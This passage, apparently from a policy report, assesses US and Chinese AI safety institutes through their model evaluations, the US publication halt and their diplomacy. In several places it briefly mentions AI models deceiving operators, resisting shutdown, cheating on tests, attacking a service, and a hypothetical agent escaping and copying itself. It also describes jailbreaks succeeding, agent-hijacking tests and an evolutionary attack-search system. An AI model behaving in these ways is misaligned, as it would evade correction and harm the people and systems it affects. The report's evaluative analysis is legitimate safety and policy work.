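Early access under Trump's order of June 2, 2026 is also voluntary and can begin up to 30 days before a model's wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The shorter window makes it easier for companies to take part but leaves testers less time to find dangers and developers less time to fix them.

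A company that refuses testing could still suffer for it, because the government has other ways to retaliate. Earlier in 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose." That dispute was not about testing, but companies that saw it might hesitate to turn testers away.

Six days after the May announcement, the Commerce Department deleted it from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, could not establish why, and neither the department nor the White House immediately commented. The same text was also on NIST's own site, and NIST had sent it out in an email bulletin, so the deletion is poor evidence that officials wanted to hide the agreements. It may, however, be an early sign of the disagreement over publicity that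 came into the open in June.

### Two American models in late 2024

The best public record of the whole process is the testing of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the model separately during a short period before its release and gave Anthropic their findings. They published the findings on November 19, four weeks after the release, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

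The accompanying technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), describes how staff worked:

1. They ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results to find faults that might have held the model back.
2. They corrected the instructions and the software.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, fixed a few remaining bugs and wrote up the findings.

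The trial run is important because a model that fails a hacking task only because of a broken tool will look safer than it is.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it took a series of actions instead of answering a single question. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

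| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the American hacking challenges, 32.5 percent is 13 tasks out of 40 and 35 percent is 14. The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks:

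0.47 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.074

That is about 7 percentage points, roughly three times the difference between the two models.

The biology results depended on whether the model had tools. The US AISI gave it multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, which PhD-level experts had also answered. Without tools, the model did much worse than the experts in every category except reading data tables in research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

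Both institutes also tried to get around the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US AISI used publicly available jailbreaks, and they worked most of the time.

In December 2024 the two institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved 45 percent of the 40 hacking challenges when it had ten tries at each, compared with 35 percent for the best other model. With one try at each, o1 solved 35 percent on average. The ten-try figure is more relevant to a real attack, because a hacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

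The institutes warned against taking either report as a sign that a model was safe to release. They had little time, and they spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might get the models to do more than the institutes did.

Neither test directly measured loss of control. The closest part tested how well a model could improve machine-learning models, since an AI system that can speed up AI research might advance faster than people can supervise it. But this measures ability and doesn't show whether a model would deceive its operators or resist being switched off.

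These reports are better evidence of commitment than the agreements behind them. A government that wanted an institute only for show, or only to promote American companies, would have had little reason to publish that an American company's safeguards usually failed. The embarrassment was mild, because other companies' safeguards failed too and Anthropic had agreed to the test. The reports are evidence of the Biden administration's commitment, and it had two months left in office when the first appeared.

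### DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

CAISI's most prominent reports since the change of government are about Chinese models. On September 30, 2025, it published an assessment of DeepSeek, which the AI Action Plan had called for. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the assessment covered three DeepSeek models, four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 19 benchmarks, or standardized tests.

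NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, and that DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak. They were also easier to hijack, meaning that an outsider could more easily make an agent follow instructions planted in an email or document. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nevertheless risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

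Only part of the report concerns frontier risk, and none of its headline findings is about loss of control. A model that is easy to jailbreak is easier to misuse, but cost, adoption and political narratives matter mainly to a government competing with China. The report called Chinese models "adversary AI," according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

CAISI published an evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026, and one of GLM-5.2 in July. The Beijing company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, so CAISI could download it and test it on rented servers without asking Z.ai.

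In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. They put its overall ability level with that of an American model from six months earlier, and its cyber ability level with one from four months earlier. To make these comparisons, they combined results from many benchmarks with a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

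p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale of the published charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a certain task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it ten times out of eleven, or about 91 percent of the time. A single ability score can conceal a good deal, however, as some of the individual results show:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
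|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Moving software to another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 matched the American models in science but fell well behind them in software and hacking. The browser test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Google Chrome, and models earned points for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to taking control of it.

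CAISI treats a low hacking score as a sign that China lags, but in terms of frontier risk, the American models were more dangerous on this measure, at least with their safeguards off. Users of the American models normally face those safeguards, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards.

GLM-5.2 had mixed results on safeguards. It refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack, so a hacker who did not state a malicious purpose would have received help. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. However, CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so confident but useless advice would have scored as badly as real help.

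The comparison of safeguards somewhat favored the American models, because CAISI tested them with their developers' extra filters and tested GLM-5.2 without any. The GLM-5.2 results fairly reflect what a criminal could run at home, but not necessarily Z.ai's own online service.

Rivalry doesn't explain everything in the report. Staff found that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 and that the model was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. They also dropped the earlier comparison of political narratives. A government interested only in discrediting Chinese AI is unlikely to have ordered either, so the staff apparently still had some freedom to report what they saw.

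The center's published tests again did not cover loss of control. Hijacking is a different risk, in which an outsider misuses an agent rather than the agent departing from its instructions by itself. The center's closest published work is research on agents that cheat on tests. Its 40 or more evaluations may include unpublished tests of deception or escape, but the gap in the public record was conspicuous by July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its model had attacked Hugging Face.

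### Scale AI's chemistry benchmark

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark developed with the center under their February 2025 agreement. It contains 600 chemistry questions, such as how to synthesize a substance, whose answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Older tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Experts wrote the questions, which Scale has kept private so that developers can't train models on them.

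FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. The models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models often recognized that a question might have a dangerous use but answered it anyway. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale's head of policy said the government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem. That is modest evidence that officials were worried about chemical weapons, since an administration that wanted only to beat China could have asked for something more commercially useful. But Scale ran the models and published the benchmark, so DualChem doesn't show that the center had gone back to publishing its own evaluations.

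### The halt in publication

The Wall Street Journal first reported the halt on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on early access. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, as relayed by Gizmodo, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

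Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Lutnick had reportedly invited him to help manage the center about two months earlier. This strengthens the critics' case that closer ties to the White House would reduce the center's independence.

Within three weeks, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, protested in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible," arguing that open findings help researchers and that the center's reports had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), presented the halt as fact.

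According to AP's November story, which ABC News carried, Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had asked in June, so AP was probably referring to later inquiries. The halt had begun by June 9.

The GLM-5.2 assessment is harder to reconcile with the reported order. Staff finished it on July 8 and the center released it on July 17, according to CAISI's online summary (2026), both more than four weeks after the order. Officials may have applied the order only to American models, made an exception for this report, or relaxed the order for a while. Since the report plainly reviewed an AI model, someone with authority must have approved its release or decided that the order did not cover it.

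The center has therefore resumed publishing only in part, if at all. AP wrote on November 8 that it "has stopped publishing its research," and in late November the center's page at NIST still featured GLM-5.2 under news and updates. No later assessment by the center is known, though it may have published something without updating the page.

### Why officials might withhold results

The White House has not publicly explained the halt. Its spokeswoman told the Journal only that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort," and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions. The press reports suggest three possible reasons.

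One is that publishing test results could be dangerous, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help criminals. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Another possible explanation is that officials wanted CAISI to stay quiet until a reorganization had settled who was in charge. In June, Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and left the NSA's director to decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's sources.

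The last possibility is that officials wanted to spare American companies embarrassment. AP's critics fear this, but nobody has produced evidence that a company asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the Journal's report, although a company can want a stronger testing office and still not want its own failures published.

Protection and embarrassment would lead officials to withhold different things:

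| Evidence | If officials are protecting dangerous information | If they are sparing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Content | They withhold methods and details | They withhold even a one-line verdict |
| Result | They treat good and bad results alike | They release mostly good ones |
| Nationality | They apply one rule to American and Chinese models | They publish only Chinese models' flaws |
| Timing | They publish once the company has fixed the flaw | They stay silent after the repair |
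| Readers | Members of Congress can see results in private | Congress gets nothing |

The GLM-5.2 report is a partial test of these explanations. Officials published a Chinese model's weaknesses during the halt, as they might if they wanted to protect American companies. However, anyone could already download GLM-5.2 and find the same weaknesses, so the report revealed little. The center also didn't need Z.ai's consent, whereas its agreements with American companies may limit what it can publish about unreleased models.

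The American scores in the report are more revealing. CAISI tested the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, and published the results. The public can't use those versions, so CAISI must have had special access. Officials evidently did not consider an overall hacking score too dangerous to release, even for the model that had alarmed them most. The danger of misuse might justify withholding methods and transcripts, but it is a weak reason to withhold summaries. The scores that CAISI did publish also showed American models in the lead.

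Reorganization explains the start of the halt better than its length. A pause to implement an order should end once agencies have implemented it, but AP still found no publications five months later. The new process might be late, or the NSA might have decided to keep everything classified.

Congress could settle much of this by asking for a list of every evaluation since May 2026, with the model, the risks tested, the overall result, and the official who decided to withhold it. Protection would be the better explanation if alarming and reassuring results were equally likely to stay secret, but the critics would be right if only the alarming ones stayed secret.

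The US center has stopped issuing public reports, but its tests are public knowledge and reportedly continue. The tests are moderate evidence that the administration takes misuse seriously, though they would also help a government that wanted to use the models for its own hacking. The halt in reporting is stronger evidence that the administration has bound itself only loosely, since a few officials were able to impose it without giving a reason. The bill that would put the center into law would not have prevented this, because it does not require publication.

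### Tests by CnAISDA's members

Three of CnAISDA's members, CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had tested AI models by mid-2025. Singer and colleagues found that some of these tests checked for answers that the government considers harmful to China's image. Others resembled American and British work, such as checking whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests was sometimes unclear.

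The most substantial example came in July 2025, during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of the most capable models. They also published an analysis applying the framework to several Chinese and foreign models.

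AI Frontiers called this a significant step forward, because Chinese testers had paid little attention to strategic deception, autonomous AI research, or the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw Chinese testing moving closer to American and British practice in both the risks it covered and its methods. The AI Frontiers commentary still judged Chinese work on evaluations and safeguards to be far less mature.

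Deception and autonomous research are much more closely related to loss of control than anything in the American center's reports on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2. A model that misleads its operators about what it is doing is harder to correct, and one that can do AI research without help could make itself or its successors more capable before anyone checked the results. A member of CnAISDA has therefore published tests that are more directly relevant than the US center's to loss of control, the risk that scientists such as Yao and Zeng have warned about most.

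The analysis may reveal little about how seriously Beijing takes frontier AI risk, because an indifferent government might also have let the laboratory publish it. Publication helped China look responsible in front of foreign guests and required little of the state. No known arrangement gives the laboratory access to a developer's models before release, as the American agreements do for the US institute, and no official is known to have acted on the laboratory's findings.

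Outsiders also can't tell what the laboratory left out. It may have withheld its worst results about Chinese companies, or results that could help someone build a weapon. The British institute held back its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so selective publication doesn't by itself show bad faith. A test that led a Chinese company to delay a model would be better evidence of commitment, as would a ministry's decision to require such tests before release.

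### The Chinese companies' safety commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT. The text closely followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries had made at the Seoul AI summit earlier that year.

The version that CnAISDA presented in July 2025 put slightly more weight on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign it, even though the company's success that January had made it China's best-known AI developer. Its reasons are unknown. It may have objected to the new wording, wanted to avoid the publicity, or never got around to signing.

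DeepSeek's absence is still some evidence that the Chinese leadership did not regard the safety commitments as important. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping in the weeks after the company's breakthrough, so they could have told him that the commitments mattered. Either nobody pressed him to sign the second version or he felt free to ignore the request, and both would be unlikely if the leadership thought the commitments important.

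No public audit of the December commitments is known, so it is uncertain whether the companies have kept them. As of 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

CnAISDA has no testers and no power over developers, so it is poorly placed to improve that record. CAICT could check what the companies do, since it tests models and its alliance collected the signatures. If CAICT published a list of which companies had kept their promises, and DeepSeek had to explain its absence, the commitments would start to put some pressure on the signatories.

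## Whether each body faces outward or inward

An AI safety institute faces inward when it works on its own country's developers, for example by testing their models or checking whether they keep their safety promises. It faces outward when it deals with the rest of the world. Outward work may be cooperation, such as agreeing with other countries on how to test a model; representation, such as speaking for the country at a summit; or competition, such as measuring how far a rival's models lag behind.

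A government that took frontier risk seriously would want its institute to do at least some domestic work, because it has far more power over companies at home than over foreign ones. The US center still does that work, but its international work has moved from cooperation toward competition with China. CnAISDA mostly represents China abroad.

### From chairing a network to promoting American AI

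On November 21, 2024, safety institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organizations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The US AISI was the network's first chair. According to Singer and colleagues, the United States committed $11 million to the network, slightly more than Congress gives the center in a year. But $3.8 million depended on the US Agency for International Development, which had lost most of its capacity by mid-2025.

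The change of government affected American diplomacy on AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's final declaration, according to the website Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events. Vance also criticized European-style regulation, which shocked some Chinese attendees who had assumed that the US and the EU agreed about AI safety. Lutnick's later instruction to the center to resist burdensome foreign rules therefore concerned Europe at least as much as China.

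In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member. The announcement gave no reason for the change in leadership, so it is unclear whether Washington wanted to step back. The new name leaves out "safety," as the names of the American and British institutes already did, but measuring what frontier models can do was always a large part of the members' work.

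In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guide advises testers on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings comparable, drawing out a model's best performance and finding bugs. Comparable settings matter because small choices can change a score. A model will usually solve more hacking challenges with ten tries at each than with one, so two institutes that allowed different numbers of tries could correctly report different scores for the same model.

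The guide builds on American work, most notably NIST AI 800-2, the US center's guidelines for automated evaluations. The center therefore still influences the network's methods, although it no longer leads the network. This is real cooperation, but it also fits Lutnick's instruction to ensure American dominance of international standards, so it is weak evidence of which motive matters more.

The US center has mostly withheld even summaries since June 2026, which fits less well with the network's discussions. Canada's institute argued in a post linked to the Seoul meeting that testers should be as open as possible and withhold only sensitive details, such as data on biological weapons or new jailbreaks.

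The center's own priorities are now mainly competitive. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas:

- support the spread of AI throughout the US economy
- shape the international environment to favor American AI
- track competition between the United States and China
- support the secure deployment of American AI
- protect American AI from adversaries

Nothing on the list is cooperation against a shared danger. But the same presentation also included tests for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, so the list doesn't cover all of the staff's work.

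### American and Chinese models in the center's output

Since Trump returned to office, the center's best-known reports on particular models have all been about Chinese ones, two on DeepSeek's models and one on GLM-5.2. The reports include American models mainly for comparison. Under Biden, its two best-known reports were about American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

Some of this imbalance comes from White House instructions. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate," publish evaluations of how closely they follow Communist Party talking points. It also told NIST to build and maintain tests related to national security, but NIST's summary of that task does not include publishing the results.

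The center's unpublished work is probably more balanced between American and Chinese models. Its agreements with American developers provide for confidential sharing of results, so its tests of American models are less likely to be made public than its tests of Chinese ones. Counting published reports would understate how much the center faces inward, though no breakdown by country of its 40 or more evaluations is public.

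AI companies normally forbid customers to attack a model's safeguards, but under those agreements they waive their terms of service so that the center's staff can try jailbreaks and look for security flaws. The government would not need such waivers from American companies if it cared only about foreign models.

Other projects have neither a foreign nor a domestic focus. To study agent hijacking, staff built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They also built an automated system that finds attacks by evolutionary search. It generates many attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and repeats. The amount of searching needed to break a model measures how well it resists a persistent attacker.

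NIST presented the results as showing how much more vulnerable Chinese models were. But the system also finds strong attacks on leading models in general, and the center could use it on any American model it can access. Tests built for competition thus give the United States some capacity to study its own models, which a later administration could build on.

The center has also planned guidelines to help developers prevent distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Distillation can help a rival catch up cheaply, so the guidelines would protect the American lead. They might also reduce misuse, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

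The center thus tends to publish the flaws of Chinese models and discuss those of American models privately. A government concerned mainly with competition would do this, but one worried about misuse might too, because companies share more when they trust testers to keep results confidential. The pattern is only slight evidence that the US government doesn't take frontier AI risk seriously, and much weaker evidence than a refusal to test American models would be.

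### CnAISDA as China's representative

CnAISDA has presented itself as China's representative from the start. At its Paris event on February 11, 2025, Xue Lan introduced it as China's equivalent of an AISI that would speak for China in dealings with institutes around the world. He connected it to the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic program China launched in 2023.

The audience was also largely foreign. More than 150 people registered on site and more than 140,000 watched online, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The participants included experts from Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley, the Brookings Institution and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers.

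Safety was only part of the program. The theme was progress in AI technology and its uses, and a speaker from a laboratory of China's industry ministry discussed AI in farming, business and health care. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for controls on advanced AI, argued that powerful systems should have to pass safety tests before release, as drugs do. The Tsinghua institute reported no agreement or joint project.

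CnAISDA also aimed its public presentation at foreigners. In 2025 its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. Singer and colleagues suggest this may be meant to stress safety abroad while keeping development as the main goal at home.

The word order may be less deliberate than it looks. Tsinghua's English account of the Paris event uses "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" near the end. Fu Ying's article about the launch used "Network" instead of "Association," and Singer and colleagues thought the choice between these words might partly be meant to avoid confusion with the international network. The English-only website is better evidence of an outward role, because a body that expected to guide Chinese developers would have wanted them to be able to read about it in Chinese.

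Beijing may not have firmly decided to limit CnAISDA to dealing with foreign institutes. Soon after the launch, Geopolitechs described it as a loose network with no secretariat and expected it mainly to represent China in talks with those institutes. But the site also suggested that the government might not have settled its approach to AI safety. If so, representing China abroad was the one job CnAISDA could do without ministries agreeing on who should test Chinese models.

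CnAISDA again addressed foreign audiences in July 2025, through its panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At the 2026 conference, on July 18, it organized a closed evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. The Tsinghua institute did not name anyone from the US center.

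Andrew Yao opened the meeting. He divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion, which presumably means that people may lose the habit of thinking for themselves. He also described his Tsinghua team's work on automating tests of frontier models. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, Xu Wei about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory about a framework for rating how mature an organization's safety work is.

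This program was closer to a safety institute's work than the Paris program was. The participants also discussed mutual recognition of standards, under which one country would accept another's safety tests. Before accepting Chinese results, Singapore's institute would need to know how Chinese testers had obtained them, so mutual recognition could force those testers to be more open. It would also help Chinese companies sell abroad, because a model that had passed at home would not need a second test. Again, the organizers reported no agreement.

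The dialogue shows that CnAISDA was still active 17 months after its launch and still brought together prominent experts. But the speakers presented their own institutions' work, so the dialogue is not evidence that CnAISDA had begun to test models itself.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On July 16, 2026, two days before the dialogue, China founded a much grander body in the same city, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement establishing it as an intergovernmental organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) said the organization aims to promote international cooperation and governance, and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair."

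Twenty-nine countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brings the total to at least 34.

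WAICO might seem to make CnAISDA unnecessary, because China now has a permanent international organization on its own soil for talks about AI. The two bodies and the older network of institutes differ a good deal, however:

| Body | Members | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| International network, since November 2024 | Government institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU | Better and more comparable tests of advanced AI |
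| CnAISDA, since February 2025 | Eight Chinese institutions | Representing China in talks with foreign institutes |
| WAICO, since July 2026 | At least 34 countries | Cooperation on AI and its governance in general |

WAICO can't easily take over CnAISDA's role, because neither the United States nor Britain is a founding member. Of the founders named in the reports, only China has a leading frontier developer. A Chinese tester who wanted to compare methods with British colleagues would still need another place to meet them, which CnAISDA's dialogue provided.

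WAICO may nevertheless take political attention away from CnAISDA. A Politburo member signed the WAICO agreement in front of the UN secretary-general, while none of the named speakers at CnAISDA's dialogue was a senior official. CnAISDA also faces competition from Chinese ministries. During the conference, the National Development and Reform Commission, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration each published plans for international work on AI, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI. Even the commission, which may be CnAISDA's sponsor, could be busy with its own program.

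After the Paris summit, Geopolitechs reported that some Chinese experts saw the network of institutes as an American attempt to set testing standards without China, and worried that Beijing would respond with a rival system. The creation of WAICO also partly confirms that worry. The network is less Western than the experts' complaint suggests, since its members include Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, but China still hasn't joined it and the United States isn't a member of WAICO.

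WAICO is a stronger commitment than CnAISDA in that China could let CnAISDA fade away quietly, but would lose face with dozens of governments if it abandoned an organization it had persuaded them to join. WAICO's stated aims commit China to international cooperation but not to any particular limit on frontier models. A wish for influence, especially among developing countries, explains those aims better than fear of losing control of AI does.

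### The US-China dialogue and the Entity List

The two governments have begun to discuss AI directly, but mostly through economic officials. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Five days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warnings about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

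Neither institute appears in these public accounts, although both specialize in part of the agenda. In November Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange good practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The US center has more experience with such tests than the Treasury does. CnAISDA's members could supply Chinese testers, but few of them are likely to have tested models before release.

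The White House had said the next meeting would take place by November, but it is unclear whether a formal session of the dialogue met that deadline. Bessent expected the two sides to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on November 19. Bessent later said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. On the day of the meeting, officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja.

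If the governments leave their institutes out of future sessions, that would be evidence against the importance of both, especially CnAISDA, whose main purpose is to represent China in such conversations. But leaders often have senior economic officials open a difficult subject and bring in technical staff later, so the institutes' absence from the first few meetings wouldn't be conclusive.

American export controls make direct contact between the institutes harder. By mid-2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, according to Singer and colleagues. American exporters generally need a license to send a listed organization software or technology covered by export controls.

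The list does not forbid conversation, and published information is generally exempt, so American and Chinese testers could discuss the network's public guide. The Americans would have more trouble sharing unpublished software for testing a model's hacking ability. CnAISDA's structure adds to the problem because BAAI is one of its eight members, so anything the Americans gave CnAISDA might reach BAAI. They could deal separately with another member, such as Tsinghua, but then CnAISDA would lose much of its value as a single point of contact.

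The House bill to establish the center in law would bar it from exchanging information with institutes in China. American officials also worry that helping Chinese testers could improve models' dangerous abilities, because developers can use a good test of whether a model can break into a network to make it better at breaking in.

Other countries have had more freedom to engage with Chinese organizations. Singer and colleagues report that the British institute had approached some of them, and that Singapore had worked with one, BAAI, on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

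### Cheap display or a response to a shared danger

Outward-facing work can require very little from a government. CnAISDA's 2026 dialogue needed a room, speakers from its member institutions, and guests who were mostly in Shanghai already. No Chinese company is known to have changed a model as a result. ASPI's newsletter calls the World AI Conference a "shopfront" for China's products and ideas about governance, and CnAISDA would be useful there to a government that wanted only to make a good impression.

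Much of the American center's outward work burdens domestic developers even less. Resisting foreign regulation and publicizing the flaws of Chinese competitors both help them. But the office is small, so the time its engineers spend on Chinese models leaves them less for American ones.

However, no country can protect itself from frontier risk by looking only at its own companies, because a dangerous model developed in one country could cause harm in all of them. At the Paris launch, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that governments can deal with deepfakes and misinformation mainly at home. He said that dealing with loss of control depends more on coordination among the major countries with the most advanced systems.

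Misuse also crosses borders. If a Chinese open-weight model could help a novice make a pathogen, tests of American models would not reveal the danger, and the disease would spread beyond China. Britain's institute also tests Chinese models. According to ASPI, the institute could get around DeepSeek's safeguards on cyberattacks simply by asking again. Britain is not in a comparable race with China, so rivalry is not the only reason to test Chinese models.

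Even meetings that produce no agreement can be useful. Suppose Beijing used the new incident channel to warn that a Chinese AI agent had escaped and was copying itself onto American servers. US officials would need someone who could judge the warning, and that person would work faster with Chinese counterparts they already knew and whose methods they understood. CnAISDA's events are an easy way to build such relationships.

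However, Cass-Beggs's argument supports coordination. Much of the current outward work, such as lobbying against foreign rules and ranking Chinese models below American ones, doesn't help countries coordinate. A country's international calls for early warning thresholds, like China's in Paris, also mean little if nobody measures whether its own models have crossed them.

Outward work is therefore better evidence of a government's commitment when it exposes its own country's developers to scrutiny, as the joint American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did. NIST still listed the British institute among the center's partners in March 2026, but no comparable joint report on an American model has appeared under Trump.

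China could take a similar step by letting Singapore's institute test a Chinese company's model before release and publish the results. Singapore and BAAI already work together, so this is more plausible than a joint test with the Americans. A government that wanted only to take part in international talks would have little reason to allow such a test, because the results could embarrass one of its leading companies in front of foreigners.

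## Frontier risk work in other parts of each government

A government that took frontier risk seriously might give the work to a ministry or intelligence agency that already has money, legal powers and staff with security clearances, instead of relying on its safety institute. The weakness of the US center and CnAISDA would then be poor evidence that either government is indifferent. This argument holds only if the other agencies work on frontier risk itself, rather than on other AI problems, and can do more than ask companies to cooperate.

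### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The best American evidence for the objection is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gives most of the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA defends civilian ones.

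| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
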